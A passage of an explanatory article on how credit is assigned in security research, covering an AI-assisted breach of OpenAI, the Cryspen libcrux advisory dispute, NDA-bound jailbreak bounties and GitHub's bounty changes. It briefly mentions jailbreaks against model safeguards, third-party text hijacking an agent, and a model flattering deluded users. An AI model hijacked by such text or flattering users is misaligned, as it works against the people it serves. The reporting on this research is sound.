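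This is a good outcome for both companies, and OpenAI's users should benefit from having these people look for flaws full-time. But the public may learn less. The three published a detailed account that embarrassed OpenAI when they were bounty hunters, and Hacktron could now lose a client by doing the same. Zhang's short announcement doesn't mention what Hacktron may publish.

### How the libcrux reports were received

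Kobeissi's reports on Cryspen's cryptographic libraries show how credit can go wrong when the maker and the finder don't trust each other. His firm, Symbolic Software, published five vulnerabilities on 5 February 2026 and submitted fixes as pull requests. The firm says that Cryspen blocked its GitHub account, closed the requests and accused it of bad faith, and that Cryspen's chief executive merged the same fixes under his own name on 9 February. Cryspen has credited Kobeissi for some of the faults. But programmers also treat the name on a change in a public repository as credit, so if the firm's account is right, the fixes were credited to the wrong person.

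Kobeissi also asked RustSec to publish advisories for two of the flaws. RustSec runs a database of vulnerabilities in Rust packages, and many programmers use a tool that automatically checks their software against it. A RustSec maintainer closed the requests without a technical reason, according to flyingpenguin, and RustSec later blocked Kobeissi. Cryspen had fixed the code by then, but programmers who relied on the tool got no warning that they needed the new version.

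Bhargavan admitted in March to The Register, a technology news site, that "we did not do great with these advisories". By 25 March the company had submitted its own advisories, with the severity ratings Kobeissi had proposed. The maintainer who had turned Kobeissi away accepted them within an hour. Users got these advisories 48 days after the flaws became public.

Cryspen's supporters have a case too. The company says it dealt with the bugs within a week. Kobeissi runs a competing firm and called his paper *Verification Theatre*. Neither Symbolic Software nor flyingpenguin mentions a private warning before the flaws became public, and without one, attackers would have heard of them as early as Cryspen did. After RustSec turned Kobeissi away, he complained to the Rust project's moderators, who banned him from its chat rooms, and then to the Rust Foundation. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda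 told The Register that this increasingly looked to him like harassment of open-source maintainers, although he thought one of the flaws seemed to be a valid security issue.

Maintainers may refuse to deal with someone they find hostile, but his report can still be right. Cryspen could have blocked Kobeissi, credited him for the fixes and filed the advisories itself in February. RustSec could have asked somebody else to write them. Kobeissi could easily have told Cryspen privately a few weeks earlier, which would have removed the best argument against him. But Cryspen and RustSec bear most of the blame for the delay, because they controlled the advisories, which users needed whatever anyone thought of Kobeissi.

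### When the finder has to keep quiet

Some programmes pay researchers on condition that they keep their work confidential. OpenAI periodically runs private bounties on particular risks, such as ChatGPT helping with biological weapons, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns*. Researchers must apply to take part. The 2025 campaigns offered up to $25,000 for a single jailbreak that worked on every question in a test set, and participants signed a non-disclosure agreement covering their prompts, the model's answers and their findings.

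A non-disclosure agreement keeps dangerous prompts from spreading, but if it also covers the result, a researcher can't even say that she broke the safeguards. The developer could still credit her by publishing her name, the date, the severity and whether a fix worked, without revealing the method.

A researcher can also protect her claim to be first without revealing what she found, by publishing only a hash of her report, the kind of short fingerprint used in attestation. Once the finding is public, she publishes the report, and anyone can check that it matches the hash. She should add a long random number to the report before hashing it, because otherwise someone could guess a short text and test the guess against the hash. A match proves that she had the report by the date she published the hash, but not that the report was correct. A strict agreement could forbid publishing even the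 hash.

Auditors also lose credit when their reports stay private. An auditor who finds a disastrous flaw for a client that never publishes can't show the work to her next client, and makers of similar software can't learn from it. But privacy lets the client repair the flaw without attackers reading about it, and probably makes the client more willing to show auditors its worst code. The case for secrecy weakens once the flaw is repaired, because secrecy then mostly protects the client's reputation.

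If OpenAI redacts its embedded assessors' most important finding, the assessors get credit for the visit but not for that finding. They regain a little of that credit if they have the right to disclose that a redaction took place.

People who study a model's behaviour often get neither money nor a CVE record. OpenAI's CVE policy excludes jailbreaks and hallucinations, and its older bounty rules state that such problems are not "individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". Since March 2026, a separate Safety Bug Bounty has covered some of them, such as text from a third party that hijacks an agent. OpenAI may also pay for other flaws that lead directly to harm and have a discrete remedy. A researcher who shows that a model flatters deluded users will struggle to identify such a remedy, and has to rely on her own publication for credit.

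### The person, the firm or the tool

Hacktron's researchers used Anthropic's Claude models, and many headlines gave the models much of the credit. One example is the headline of Rai's article, *OpenAI tightens AI safety rules as Claude exposes flaws in its systems*, though the article itself names Pedhapati and Jaiswal and describes Claude as a tool they used.

The work was more evenly divided between the researchers and Claude. The researchers suspected that the forum could lead to OpenAI's other services and noticed that it handled one image format in an unusual way. They asked Claude Opus 4.8 to examine the library behind it, and the model found that the library was missing repairs. It could not turn the flaw into a working attack, but Claude Opus 5 could, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hackers breach OpenAI using Claude tools, gaining access to employee accounts*. The researchers then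 uploaded the image and carried out the rest by hand. Their version of Claude had fewer restrictions on security work, so an ordinary customer might not have got the same help.

The byline on Hacktron's article names the three people, and the text names the models. This seems right, because a person, unlike a model, can answer questions about a report and take responsibility if it is wrong or if the testing went too far. Naming the model and its version is still useful, because defenders can run the same model on their own code and learn what an attacker with similar access could do. The CVE format can already record this under its "tool" role.

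When a firm credits its product first, as Anthropic does by calling flaws "Claude-discovered", the credit also advertises the product. The claim may be true, but readers can't tell from it how much of the work people did, such as choosing the target or ruling out false alarms, and buyers of the tool would need to know that.

### Too many reports

Credit and bounties are based on the assumption that a report takes effort to write. A language model can now produce a plausible report in minutes, and somebody has to read it. According to Clubic, the maintainers of curl, a program for transferring data, ended their bounty in January 2026 after a surge of unreliable reports, many written with AI. Google's October freeze on some open-source reports had a similar cause.

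Good reports can also overwhelm maintainers, and filtering out bad ones would not solve this problem. In March HackerOne paused its Internet Bug Bounty, which pays people for finding flaws in open-source software. HackerOne said AI-assisted research was uncovering flaws faster than maintainers could deal with them, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Launches Daybreak for AI-Powered Vulnerability Detection and Patch Validation* (2026).

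GitHub kept its programme open but split it in two. It had seen a sharp rise in reports that showed no real security impact, including purely theoretical attacks, according to Help Net Security's *GitHub revamps bug bounty program with new VIP tier, payout changes* (2026). The table combines the old rates from The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026) with the new ones.

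| Severity | Public programme before | Public programme since 27 July 2026 | Invited researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | $617–$2,000 | $250 | $1,000 |
| Medium | $4,000–$10,000 | $2,000 | $7,500 |
| High | $10,000–$20,000 | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Critical | $20,000–$30,000 or more | $10,000 | $30,000 or more |

Invited researchers get roughly what all researchers used to get, while others get at most half the old minimum. To qualify for an invitation, a researcher needs one critical-severity finding, two high, four medium or seven low. GitHub (2026) describes the aim as "you don't earn more by submitting more". Newcomers may submit up to four reports while they build a record on HackerOne.

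The limit on reports probably does more than the lower payments to reduce the flood of submissions. Suppose someone sends AI-written reports that cost $1 each, and one in 500 describes a genuine medium-severity flaw. At the old minimum payment of $4,000, each report would have earned $8 on average. At $2,000 it would earn $4, which is still a profit. GitHub's staff, spending 20 minutes on each report, would work 167 hours for each genuine flaw. But a sender limited to four reports can expect to earn only $16 in total, which is hardly worth the trouble unless the sender can keep opening new accounts.

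The same limit does little harm to an honest newcomer if her first reports are good. The lower payments hurt her more, because two high-severity flaws now earn her $10,000, while an invited researcher would get $40,000 for them. Some talented people may look elsewhere before they qualify.

OpenAI raised its payments while GitHub cut its public ones, but both companies now pay more to people with a track record and, in different ways, for reports that engineers can use immediately. OpenAI did not present its change as a response to AI-written reports.

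The rise in duplicate reports also affects credit, because the older OpenAI rules promise it only to the first person to report a flaw that leads to a change. The security researcher Himanshu Anand, quoted by The Hacker News, describes ten unrelated researchers finding the same bug within six weeks. If a $5,000 reward goes only to the first, the other nine are paid nothing and the average across all ten is $500.

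Sometimes the company has already found the flaw that an outside researcher reports. OpenAI's engineers, for example, use its models to search its own products for flaws. If the company says it already knew about a flaw, the researcher has no way to check. The company could publish a hash of each internal finding on the day of discovery, and reveal the matching text to anyone whose report it rejects as a duplicate.
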